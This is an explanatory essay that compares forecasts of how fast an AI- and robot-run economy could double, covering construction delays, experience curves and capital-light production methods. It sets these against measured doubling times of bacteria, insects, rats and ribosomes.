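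| | Free labour | Robots and computing included | The same, with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Steady doubling time | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

A small example shows why the first doubling is so slow. Suppose an economy has one unit of machine works, which makes one unit of machinery a year, and 20 units of power stations. If the machine works built only power stations, it would need 20 years to double them. Building more machine works first is faster. After three years of copying itself, the machine works has grown to 20 units, which can double the power stations in one more year, so the first doubling takes four years. The next takes only 1.7 years, because the economy now has many more machine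 works for each power station.

If plants run day and night, the robot population in the full model passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's production estimates and finds them broadly similar, allowing for a delay while the first robot factories open. The comparison makes his robot numbers more credible, but it doesn't test his electricity figures because Epoch AI didn't study electricity.

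The model omits the prices needed to draw resources into the new industries. In his August article, Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories during the boom.

### Delays, saving and old buildings

Construction delays slow the start considerably. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long utilities would take to double once, with plants running day and night, under different average waits for new capital and different limits on the share of output that the economy invests.

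| Largest share of output invested | No wait | Half-year wait | One-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Each extra month of waiting adds about three months to the first doubling, because the economy has to build machine works, use those to build more machine works, and then build power stations, with a wait at every step. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. If the wait is half a year and half of output is invested, the second doubling would take another 2.3 years.

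Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. But even investing 50% would be a drastic change for the United States, where private investment is about 18% of GDP. On the model's fastest path, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, while consumption stays fixed. With only 20% invested and no construction delays, the first doubling would take a little under six years.

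Binder also tested an idea similar to Forethought's point that existing factories could switch to making robots. He let his planner dismantle old capital and reuse its parts, which saved a few months at most. Much of the existing capital is housing, and most of the rest makes things that people still need. This result is compatible with Forethought's point, because converting a car plant could help robot makers a great deal without doing much for power stations.

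Binder's model also starts with an automated economy that already works well. In practice, investors might hesitate, and the first automated building projects would probably be slow. But industry may have shifted towards robots and machinery before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

### Human workers directed by AI

Output might rise substantially before robots can do most physical work. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch them and advise them in real time. AI systems also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. This stage could start before full automation because it needs better AI but not better robots.

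Forethought gets its tenfold gain by multiplying three factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms, and 2 for people who move from office jobs to manual work. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

The factor for workers has some support from the studies described earlier, where it ranges from 1.6 to 1.9. Forethought rounds this up because AI might improve on even the best human methods. But if performance follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 reaches the level those figures are based on. Instructions can pass on what such workers know, but not necessarily their strength, dexterity or motivation.

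The factor of 3 for firms is near the top of Forethought's range of 1.7 to 3.7. It may also overlap with the first factor, since some firms are more productive because they employ better workers. Forethought cites no evidence for the final factor of 2, writing only that the gain "could easily be another 2X".

Multiplying the studies' low figures together, and then their high figures, gives a range of 5 to 14 if the final factor stays at 2. This range still assumes that doubling the workforce would double output with the same equipment. In a standard economic model where wages make up two-thirds of income, it multiplies output by only about 1.6. If the same limit applies to the gain from better workers, the range falls to about 4 to 9, and Forethought's central factors give 7.6 instead of 12.

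Such a gain would be most useful in the industries that make capital goods. In the machine works example, if the same equipment made twice as much, the first doubling would take two years instead of four. The gain would be smaller if the extra workers needed extra machine tools. It would also be limited in the long run, because people can only work so efficiently.

### A million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a much faster start, in which a superintelligent AI becomes available to the public in mid-2028 and manages the special economic zones described earlier. It directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Forethought's first stage. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

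The implied doubling time depends on the starting point. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for production in 2025 and at the end of 2027.

| Starting point | Robots per month at the start | Time to reach 1 million a month | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, mid-2025 | 1,300 | 42 months | 4.4 months |
| Humanoids, end of 2027, with slower growth | 17,000 | 12 months | 2.0 months |
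| Humanoids, mid-2028, if they keep doubling every six months | 85,000 | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms together, mid-2025 | 56,000 | 42 months | 10 months |

The scenario includes various robots, not just humanoids, so the last row may be the fairest comparison. If vacuum cleaners and drones counted, the world would already make about 4 million robots a month. But the zones' robots help build factories and laboratories, and few of today's machines could do that. The scenario requires production of general-purpose robots to double about every two months during 2028.

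This is compatible with the scenario's claim that the zones' economy would take about a year to double without outside trade. Robots are a small part of what the zones have to build, and robot production can grow much faster than the rest of the zones' output while it remains small. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that trade matters most early on, when the zones depend on shipments from the human economy and can take apart its unused equipment.

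The scenario models the conversion on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a million superintelligent AIs could manage a similar conversion about five times faster, but say they are very uncertain. After the wartime shock, American fighter plane production doubled every 8.1 months and tank production every 5.6 months. Robot production that doubled every two months would be growing three to four times faster, which is consistent with their estimate.

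A million robots a month is 12 million a year, slightly above the range that Epoch AI considers plausible three years after a surge in demand. A fivefold speedup would shorten those three years to about seven months, close to the half-year that the scenario allows. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly over how much superintelligent management could speed up the work.

Nobody has measured that speed-up. If AI eliminated only the time people spend on design, planning and decisions, a conversion would go five times faster only if those activities took up 80% of it. The physical work at a plant like Ford's in Louisville would then have to take just seven to nine weeks. Some of the remaining work could also go faster, since much of the time in a new plant is spent testing equipment and developing the process. But making 12 million humanoids a year to Epoch AI's design would require 72 million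 planetary reducers, 24 times current production, and manufacturers would first have to build the machines that cut the gears. A superintelligent designer might avoid this problem by designing robots that use fewer reducers.

The later dates are harder to reconcile with Binder's results. By early 2030, about a year and a half after the zones first appear, the robot economy has filled them and spread over large parts of the ocean. In Binder's model, utilities need at least 2.4 years to double, even with no construction delays and plants running day and night. He holds technology fixed, so the scenario would have to rely on better designs from the start. It does describe the AI's designs as generations ahead.

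The dates also depend on when superintelligence arrives. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A delay would push every date later without changing the growth rates.

### Doubling every year under a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) recommends, rather than predicts, a more cautious future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even then, growth is supposed to roughly double every year.

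The scenario's figures show that this means output doubles. Taken literally, it would mean the growth rate doubles, which would take growth from 3% a year to 96% after five years and 192% after six. In the scenario, GDP grows by about 85% a year around 2032 and 2033, doubling every 13 or 14 months, and governments limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power. The rate is therefore partly a political choice, and the scenario isn't independent evidence of how fast factories could copy themselves.

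Robots alone probably couldn't produce such growth by then. If the world is making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, as Epoch AI considers plausible, and production then doubles every year, there would be roughly 25 to 50 million humanoids by the end of 2032. Even if each robot replaced four workers, they would do the work of 100 to 200 million people, while billions of people do physical work.

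Electricity would also be a problem, because on Binder's timetable utilities begin to double at close to their steady rate only after the second doubling, about four to seven years after full automation. The scenario's GDP could still grow by 85% before then if much of the increase came from software and other services, or if AI made human workers far more productive. Factories, mines and power stations wouldn't have to grow as fast.

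### Objections about building time

Readers of the scenario have questioned whether the construction it describes could happen on schedule. One argued that power stations, grid connections, chip plants and their equipment might hold up growth for years. The same reader pointed out a possible circularity, in that robots must be reliable before they can build infrastructure quickly, but the scenario relies on that infrastructure to support the AI progress that would improve the robots.

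The authors replied that such bottlenecks already slow growth in the scenario, though not enough to prevent the rates it describes. They also expect robotics to advance with the rest of AI, so that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to making robots that can build and run power stations, mines and chip plants. This answer is weaker than the first, because an AI's ability to do research on a computer doesn't show that a robot's joints will survive months of heavy work.

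Another reader, who had spent a lot of time in industrial environments, thought self-building factories would take years to get running even in an extremely aggressive case. Permits and raw material deliveries would cause delays, and even folding sheet metal is very hard to automate. The reader also compared an industrial company, SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and is only now reaching the stock market, with software firms of a similar age, which became household names nearly a decade earlier.

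SpaceX's history is weak evidence about how fast factories can be copied, because the company had to invent its products and find customers. Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, is a closer comparison. But Tesla already had a working design, experienced staff and established suppliers. The first robot-run mine or chip plant would have fewer of these advantages, so the objection is more convincing for the first plants than for later copies.

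Binder replies to the related objection that new technology spreads slowly. He expects firms to adopt AI workers more quickly than they adopted cars or trains, because adopting them would be more like hiring skilled labour. He may be right, but faster adoption wouldn't shorten the time it takes to build a power station.

In Binder's model, slow building lengthens the first doubling by about three months for each extra month of waiting. If that pattern continued, an average wait of two years, or about four years of construction, would lengthen the first doubling to nearly nine years, even with more than 70% of output invested.

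## How the doubling time could shorten

Binder derives a doubling time of about a year from American statistics, assuming that factories keep today's production methods. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap, while capital would be valuable because it could help build more capital. Owners would therefore prefer methods that need less equipment, including some that American firms abandoned decades ago. On Binder's figures, known methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

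Forecasts of doubling in weeks, days or hours depend on machines becoming cheaper to build as factories gain experience, which could make each doubling faster than the one before.

### Using less capital

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year. This rate assumes that plants run day and night and that builders work as fast as they have on the best projects. It accounts for the cost of robots and computing but not the rising cost of mining and energy.

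Binder first removes everything that industry buys only because it employs people, such as lunches, offices, payroll systems and drivers' cabs. This raises the growth rate to 0.88. The largest savings in capital come from office and commercial buildings. He is more confident in this step than in the next three.

Better management could shorten the doubling time modestly. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of this gap, since the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes half the gain would save labour, which would already be cheap.

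Shorter-lived equipment could shorten the doubling time further. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would do most of its work when it was a negligible part of the economy. Suppose a $100 machine lasts 30 years and a $70 machine does the same work but lasts ten. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the share that wears out each year. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $8 a year and the cheaper one $10.50, but at 70% interest they cost $73 and $56, so the cheaper one is better.

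Binder sets a limit on how far engineers could reduce the cost of each type of equipment. Reaching those limits, with nothing else changed, would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85, and about half of the gain would come from buildings. But the limits are an AI model's engineering estimates, not based on measurements, and Binder isn't sure they are achievable.

The last change is to use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wage of the worker they replace. In his calculation, half of all industries respond by more than halving the machinery they use per unit of output. The calculation relies on studies of how firms react to small changes in wages, which may be a poor guide to how they would react to a 92% fall.

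Together, better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour raise the growth rate from 0.88 to 1.28, or to 1.41 if equipment reaches the engineering limits.

### Production methods from 1947

American industry once used much less capital per unit of output. The maximum rate at which the economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with machines. Binder gives the example of a steel mill that needed fifty workers in 1947 and needs only five today, but with far more machinery. If robots make workers cheap, the older mill is the better choice because it needs less capital.

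Binder therefore uses a computer to choose the cheapest method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 products are similar enough across the years to compare. A plant that uses a 1972 method must also use construction and legal services from 1972, but robots and computers always come from the 2017 economy. The computer chooses methods from the oldest tables for many heavy industrial goods and from the 1987 table for most machinery.

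| Methods allowed | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Today's, without the costs of human presence | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, without the costs of human presence | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all comparable goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

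The fourth row has the best support because it compares goods in physical units such as tons and kilowatt-hours. The last row also compares inflation-adjusted values, which can't fully account for changes in quality. Some old plants may also look cheap because they lacked modern pollution controls.

Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. He thinks known methods couldn't push the rate much higher. The range is plausible for factories but harder to defend for their energy supply. He hasn't recalculated the effect of depletion for the new mix of methods. By his estimates, an economy of today's size that doubled every six months on fossil fuels would run out of oil within 14 months, and today's solar panels can't support growth above 0.64 per year. Growth that fast would therefore need a lot of gas and coal, or a new kind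 of power system.

Consumption would slow growth too. With Binder's earlier assumptions about saving, maximum growth rates of 1 and 2 per year fall to 0.6 and 1.27, which means doubling every 14 and seven months respectively.

One reader of Binder's post proposed shrinking the machinery as well. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, and the reader calculated that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and the miniature factories would also have to build full-sized goods.

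### Experience curves

An experience curve is the observed fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. If cost halves after every n doublings, then

cost = starting cost × (growth in cumulative production)^(−1/n).

With n = 3, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 21%. Forethought collected values of n from published studies of other industries because it found no trustworthy data for robots. The last column shows the fall in cost per doubling for each value.

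| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost (n) | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 | 50% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |

The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and Moore's law relate costs to cumulative spending on research, while the others relate costs to the number of units produced. Applying these three figures to robots means assuming that research on robots doubles whenever the robot population does. Forethought considers this roughly reasonable, because more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment.

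Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Between 2018 and 2025 the stock of industrial robots doubled and their average price fell by roughly 15%, which corresponds to about four doublings, in the slower part of that range. This is a rough check because it ignores inflation and changes in the types of robot factories bought.

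### Growth that speeds itself up

Forethought assumes that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Let K be the stock of robots relative to its starting size, and g₀ the growth rate at the start. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings of the stock, it equals g₀ · K^(1/n), so

dK/dt = g₀ · K^(1 + 1/n).

The solution is

K = (1 − g₀t/n)^(−n),

which becomes infinite at t = n/g₀. If the growth rate at the start corresponds to a doubling time of one year, g₀ is 0.69. With n = 3, the formula then diverges after about 4.3 years.

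The date is finite because each doubling takes only 79% as long as the one before. The first takes 10.7 months, the second 8.5 and the third 6.8. Infinitely many doublings take 4.3 years in total, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

| Size of the stock | Years since the start | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 year |
| 8 | 2.2 | 6 months |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3 months |
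| 1,000 | 3.9 | 5 weeks |
| 1 million | 4.28 | 3.7 days |
| 1 billion | 4.32 | 9 hours |

No real stock of robots can become infinite, so the formula must fail before 4.3 years have passed. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes this point about similar equations for AI research. Such an equation can describe the early part of a process well but fail later, when a limit it leaves out begins to matter. The first few rows of the table are therefore much more credible than the last two.

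The date also depends heavily on n. It is 1.4 years if n is 1 and 7.2 years if n is 5.

### A billion times as many robots

Forethought used experience curves to estimate how short the doubling time could become before growth reached the Earth's limits. It reasoned that energy would set the limit. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If robots were as efficient as people and used 5% of the sunlight, the Earth could support 100 trillion of them. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so the number could grow about a billionfold.

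If cost halves with every n doublings of production, it also falls tenfold with every n tenfold increases. If production grew a billionfold, the doubling time, which starts at a year, would therefore shorten by 9/n orders of magnitude.

| n | The doubling time shortens by a factor of | Final doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 6 days |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9 hours |
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.03 seconds |

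Forethought describes these results as a few days, a few hours and less than a second. It thinks they suggest that robots could reach the doubling times of insects and small animals before filling the planet.

The longest and shortest times differ by a factor of 16 million, although every value of n is within the range Forethought considers likely. An extrapolation this sensitive to n provides almost no evidence about the final speed. The result for n = 1 is also physically impossible for an economy that covers the Earth. In 0.03 seconds, light travels about 9,500 kilometres, less than the Earth's diameter, so an order for parts couldn't reach the other side of the planet within one doubling.

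The nine-hour figure may require more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. If a robot weighs 50 kilograms and takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, growing from 50 trillion robots to 100 trillion in nine hours would take about 40 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in that time. If robots took a tenth as much energy to make, it would still take four times the sunlight. Forethought's limit includes the energy robots use while working, but not the energy needed to build them.

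The starting point is also questionable, because humanoids can multiply a billionfold only while there are so few of them, and steelworks and power stations are already common. Forethought estimates elsewhere in its note that world energy use could grow by three or four orders of magnitude. If the whole economy grew that much, the doubling time would fall to 2.5 to 5 weeks with n = 3, but only to 8 to 13 weeks with n = 5.

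### Whether a superintelligence would learn faster

Past experience curves show how costs fell when human engineers did the designing. A commenter on Forethought's note argued that superintelligent designers should need fewer doublings of cumulative production to halve a cost, because they would learn more from each experiment.

Davidson replied that this would probably bring a one-time gain and leave the slope of the curve unchanged. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, it would know as much after building 10 billion robots as people would after building 100 billion. Costs would drop suddenly when it took over, then continue to fall at the usual rate with each doubling of cumulative production.

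The reader asked whether the same would apply to ten-year-olds running a robot company. Davidson thought they would probably get stuck early, perhaps before they could make a working robot. He suggested that people might also reach a plateau that a superintelligence could pass. But a permanently steeper curve would require the superintelligence's advantage over people to keep growing, from tenfold to more than a thousandfold, and he saw no reason for that to happen.

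The reader answered that skill can replace trial and error altogether. Modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first attempt, whereas an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson agreed that a superintelligence might discover better ways to learn, as people did with the scientific method, and that its advantage could become very large. He wasn't sure whether this would look like one big jump or a steeper curve.

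At first it would hardly matter which side was right. With n = 3, a one-time tenfold gain in learning per robot multiplies the growth rate by 2.2, and the formula diverges after 2.0 years instead of 4.3. With a steeper curve (n = 1.5), it diverges after 2.2 years. But after a thousandfold increase in robots, the doubling time would be 17 days with the one-time gain and less than four days with the steeper curve. Neither side offered data on how much a superintelligence would learn from each robot.

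### When cheaper machines don't bring faster growth

Costs can fall without an economy becoming able to copy itself faster, as happened in American industry after 1947. Where labour is already cheap, only savings in capital, materials and energy can speed up growth much. A robot economy would create strong incentives to find such savings, but past experience curves don't show how quickly they would come, because the curves combine savings of every kind.

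Costs may also stop falling. Davidson expects them to level off as a technology approaches its limits, until research produces a new approach. Even if only a tenth of the cost of capital goods couldn't fall, total cost could drop at most tenfold, and a doubling time of one year could never fall below about five weeks.

Forethought also acknowledges that the costs of factories, machines or infrastructure may fall more slowly with experience than the cost of robots. Suppose that half of the economy's payback time comes from capital with n = 3 and half from capital with n = 10. After ten doublings, the cost of the first half has fallen tenfold, but the cost of the second has only halved. The doubling time would be 3.6 months, compared with 1.2 months if all capital had n = 3. Shortening it further would depend almost entirely on the capital with n = 10. Robots are a small share of what the economy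 has to copy, so a steep experience curve for robots alone would hardly shorten the doubling time.

### Waiting for new machines

A lower price also doesn't speed up physical processes such as the curing of concrete. Binder shortens construction times for an economy run by AI by removing the time spent on permits and assuming that robot crews work around the clock, but he keeps a minimum time for curing concrete, starting up chip plants and similar processes. He reduces the time an advanced chip spends in production from about 90 days now to about 30.

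Such waits matter more as growth speeds up. The next table applies the earlier correction for an average wait to an economy that would double in a year if new capital entered use immediately.

| Fall in the cost of capital | Doubling time with no wait | With a one-month wait | With a six-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
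| 100 times | 4 days | 15 days | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 times | 9 hours | 7 days | 4 weeks |

With a six-month wait, making capital a thousand times cheaper shortens the doubling time only about 16-fold. If the wait never shortened, growth would still accelerate as costs fell, but it would no longer become infinite on a particular date. Forethought reaches the same conclusion about AI research, where the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop must shrink towards zero for growth to become infinite.

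Learning could shorten the wait as well as reduce the cost. Factories might deliver buildings in finished sections or use materials that set faster. But experience curves measure cost, so they provide little evidence about how far the wait could fall. An economy that doubled every day would double thirty times during a one-month wait, so its capital would have to be about a billion times as productive as it would need to be with no wait.

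## How fast cells and insects double, and why

Forethought bases its upper limit for robot growth on animals. It says fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Biologists have measured doubling times from under ten minutes for one bacterium to years for others. Doubling times depend on food, temperature and death rates as well as species.

### Measured doubling times

*Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from salt marshes, has the shortest doubling time on record. *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Bacterium Vibrio natriegens Strain DSMZ 759* (Maida, Bosi and colleagues, 2013) credits Eagon with first reporting the figure of 9.8 minutes, in 1962. *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering* gives a doubling time of 15 minutes in a rich broth with three added salts, and 9.8 minutes when the broth contains sea salt instead. According to *Unraveling the impact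 of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, cultures have doubled in under ten minutes only for short periods.

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is the usual standard of comparison. In *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times*, Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010) report that one strain grown at 37 °C doubled in 17 to 18 minutes in a rich broth and in 51 to 54 minutes in a simpler medium made from a fixed list of chemicals.

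The best source for yeast, algae and duckweed is *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022), which surveys 934 kinds of organism. It adjusts each maximum growth rate to 20 °C and fits a line for each group, relating growth rate to dry mass. The table applies these lines to organisms of typical mass, so the three results are group averages, not measurements of single species.

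| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 9.8 minutes | Rich broth with sea salt, 37 °C | Maida and colleagues |
| *E. coli* | 17–18 minutes | Rich broth, 37 °C | Irwin and colleagues |
| *E. coli* | 51–54 minutes | Defined medium, 37 °C | Irwin and colleagues |
| Yeast (15 picograms) | about 3 hours | Near-ideal, 20 °C | Line fitted by Lynch and colleagues |
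| Green alga (10 picograms) | about 12 hours | Near-ideal, 20 °C | Line fitted by Lynch and colleagues |
| Duckweed (100 micrograms) | about 2.3 days | Near-ideal, 20 °C | Line fitted by Lynch and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | 2.5–4 days | Laboratory, 25 °C | Laboratory life tables |
| Rat | about 6 weeks | Plentiful food, some deaths | Worked example below, not a measurement |

The doubling times in the 20 °C rows are long partly because of the temperature. A typical bacterium the size of *E. coli* would take about 2.3 hours to double at 20 °C, according to the same survey's line for bacteria. Species of the same mass also differ about tenfold in growth rate, so a fast green alga might double in around four hours. The artificial alga in *AI 2027*, which doubles twice a day, would be no faster than an average natural one.

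### Dividing cells and growing populations

If every cell divides once an hour and none die, the population doubles every hour. If some cells are lost, the population grows at the rate of division minus the rate of loss. Bacteria in a healthy gut keep dividing, but their numbers stay roughly constant because the body expels about as many as division adds.

Nobody can easily watch bacteria divide inside an animal. Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, used mutations as a clock. They compared the number of mutations a species accumulates per year in nature with the number it acquires per generation in the laboratory:

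doubling time in hours = 8,760 × (mutations per generation / mutations per year),

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. For *E. coli*, the rates are 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA site per generation and 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ per site per year, which gives about 15 hours. That is some 45 times the 20 minutes that *E. coli* needs in the laboratory.

| Species | Laboratory | Wild (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
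| *Vibrio cholerae* | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 30 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 15 hours |
| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 hours |

The estimates are rough, and the one for *E. coli* has a standard error of 7.7 hours. Stress may cause more mutations per generation in the wild, which would make the true times longer than estimated. But natural selection removes some mutations before anyone can count them, and Gibson and colleagues calculate that this makes their estimates about 37% too long. Neither problem could plausibly explain a 45-fold difference. For *Pseudomonas*, an independent method based on the number of ribosomes in cells from a patient's lungs gave 1.9 to 2.4 hours, which agrees well with the table.

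Doubling times in the wild are also averages over periods of growth and dormancy. A gut bacterium might divide quickly after its host eats and then hardly at all for the rest of the day.

### From daughters to doubling times

An animal doesn't split in two, so its population growth depends on how many young it has, how many survive, and how soon they breed. Let R be the number of daughters per female who survive to breed, and G the generation time, or the average age of mothers when their daughters are born. The number of females grows R-fold in each generation, so e^(rG) = R, where r is the growth rate. This gives

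r ≈ ln(R) / G,

and the doubling time is ln 2 / r, as before.

Fruit flies illustrate the formula. According to *Thermal and nutritional environments during development exert different effects*, a young female in warm conditions lays 30 to 45 eggs a day. At 40 a day, she lays 400 in ten days, and about 200 of them are female. If all 200 survived and G were 12 days, r would be 5.3 / 12 = 0.44 per day, and the population would double in 1.6 days.

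Real flies are slower. In one laboratory experiment at 25 °C, each female produced 79 daughters on average and the generation time was 16 days. The table shows the effect of changing either number.

| Surviving daughters (R) | Generation time (G) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 days | 1.6 days |
| 200 | 16 days | 2.1 days |
| 79 (measured) | 16 days (measured) | 2.5 days |
| 20 | 16 days | 3.7 days |
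| 2 | 16 days | 16 days |
| 1 | 16 days | Never |

Moderate mortality has little effect on the growth rate, which depends on the logarithm of R. If nine in ten daughters die, R falls from 200 to 20, but the doubling time lengthens by less than 80%. Once R is close to one, however, small further losses stop growth. In the wild, R must average about one over many years, or fly populations would keep growing.

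Breeding earlier can speed up population growth almost as much as having many more young. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* reports on house flies from five dairies near Riyadh. The slowest-growing population had 33 daughters per female, a generation time of 30 days and a doubling time of 5.9 days. The fastest had 89 daughters per female, a generation time of 24 days and a doubling time of 3.7 days. Raising the slowest population's number of daughters to 89 would cut its doubling time to 4.6 days, while shortening its generation time to 24 days instead would cut it to 4.8 days.

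The formula is an approximation, because daughters born early have more time to produce young of their own. *Threshold temperatures and thermal requirements of black soldier fly Hermetia illucens* uses the exact method, the Euler-Lotka equation. In its basic form, r is the number that makes

Σ e^(−rx) · lₓ · mₓ = 1,

where lₓ is the share of females who survive to age x and mₓ is the number of daughters they have at that age. Suppose the fly with 200 daughters has half of them on day 10 and half on day 14. The average is still 12 days, but the exact doubling time is 1.5 days instead of 1.6.

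Measured fruit fly populations double in about 2.3 days at 29 °C and six days at 18 °C, so Forethought's figure of "days" is correct for laboratory conditions. House flies fall in the same range. Flour beetles are at the slow end. The University of Texas's *Population Growth and Regulation* gives their maximum growth rate as 0.12 per day, which means they double in just under six days.

Forethought's six-week doubling time for rats is also plausible. If a female has her first litter at 90 days and four more 30 days apart, her average age when giving birth is 150 days. With ten young per litter, half of them female, she has 25 daughters. If they all survive to breed, the doubling time is 4.6 weeks. If half survive, it is 5.9 weeks, or 5.3 by the exact equation. If only a fifth survive, it is more than nine weeks. Doubling in six weeks therefore requires plentiful food and few predators, and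 wild rats could sustain it only while they spread into new territory.

### How fast a ribosome could copy itself

A ribosome is the molecular machine that builds a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. It joins small molecules called amino acids into chains. According to *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*, an *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids in its proteins and can add 21 a second. To make a full set of its own proteins, it needs

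7,400 / 21 ≈ 350 seconds, or about six minutes.

If each ribosome built one copy of itself and the new ones all started work together, the doubling time would be six minutes. In a real cell, thousands of ribosomes add proteins to a common pool, and each new ribosome starts work as soon as it is complete. This reduces the minimum doubling time by a factor of ln 2, to about four minutes, as it did for the one-arm machines that built copies together.

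No cell gets close to that, because ribosomes also have to make everything else: the enzymes that process food, the proteins in the cell membrane, and the machinery that copies DNA. Biologists have found that growth in bacteria follows a simple law, which Pugatch and Bar-on (2018), in *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate*, write as

μ = α / τ,

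where μ is the growth rate, α the share of ribosomes that are making ribosomal proteins, and τ the six minutes one ribosome needs to make a full set. They use a measured value for α of 28.5% in *E. coli*. That gives μ = 0.0475 per minute and a doubling time of 14.6 minutes.

The law leaves out the time that finished proteins take to come together as a working ribosome. Pugatch and Bar-on estimate this at about six minutes in cells that double every 21 minutes, three times the usual estimate. If ribosomes never pause between proteins, their equation is very nearly

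μ = (α / τ) × e^(−μS),

where S is the assembly time. This is the same correction as for factories that wait before entering use. With S at six minutes, the doubling time rises from 14.6 to about 18 minutes, which matches Irwin and colleagues' measurement in rich broth. Pauses or slower protein production could account for the remaining three minutes in a cell that takes 21.

The old ribosomes go on making proteins for the next generation during assembly, so the delay slows growth much less than it would if they stood idle. *E. coli* copies its DNA in a similar way. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* reports that copying the whole chromosome takes about 40 minutes, twice as long as the fastest cells take to divide. These cells start new copies before earlier ones are complete, so a newborn cell inherits chromosomes that are already partly copied.

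Fast-growing cells need more ribosomes, and each ribosome also makes protein faster. When *E. coli* grows five times as fast, it makes protein 15 times as fast with only nine times as many ribosomes, according to *Colloidal Physics Modeling Reveals How Per-Ribosome Productivity Increases with Growth Rate*. *Vibrio natriegens* is well equipped to make ribosomes. *Is faster always better?* reports that it has at least 13 sets of genes for ribosomal RNA, which along with protein makes up ribosomes, compared with seven in *E. coli*. If its ribosomes were the same size and speed as those of *E. coli*, 42% of them would have to be making ribosomal proteins for the cell to double in 9.8 minutes, even with instant assembly. That share would be lower if its ribosomes work faster, as they may well do.

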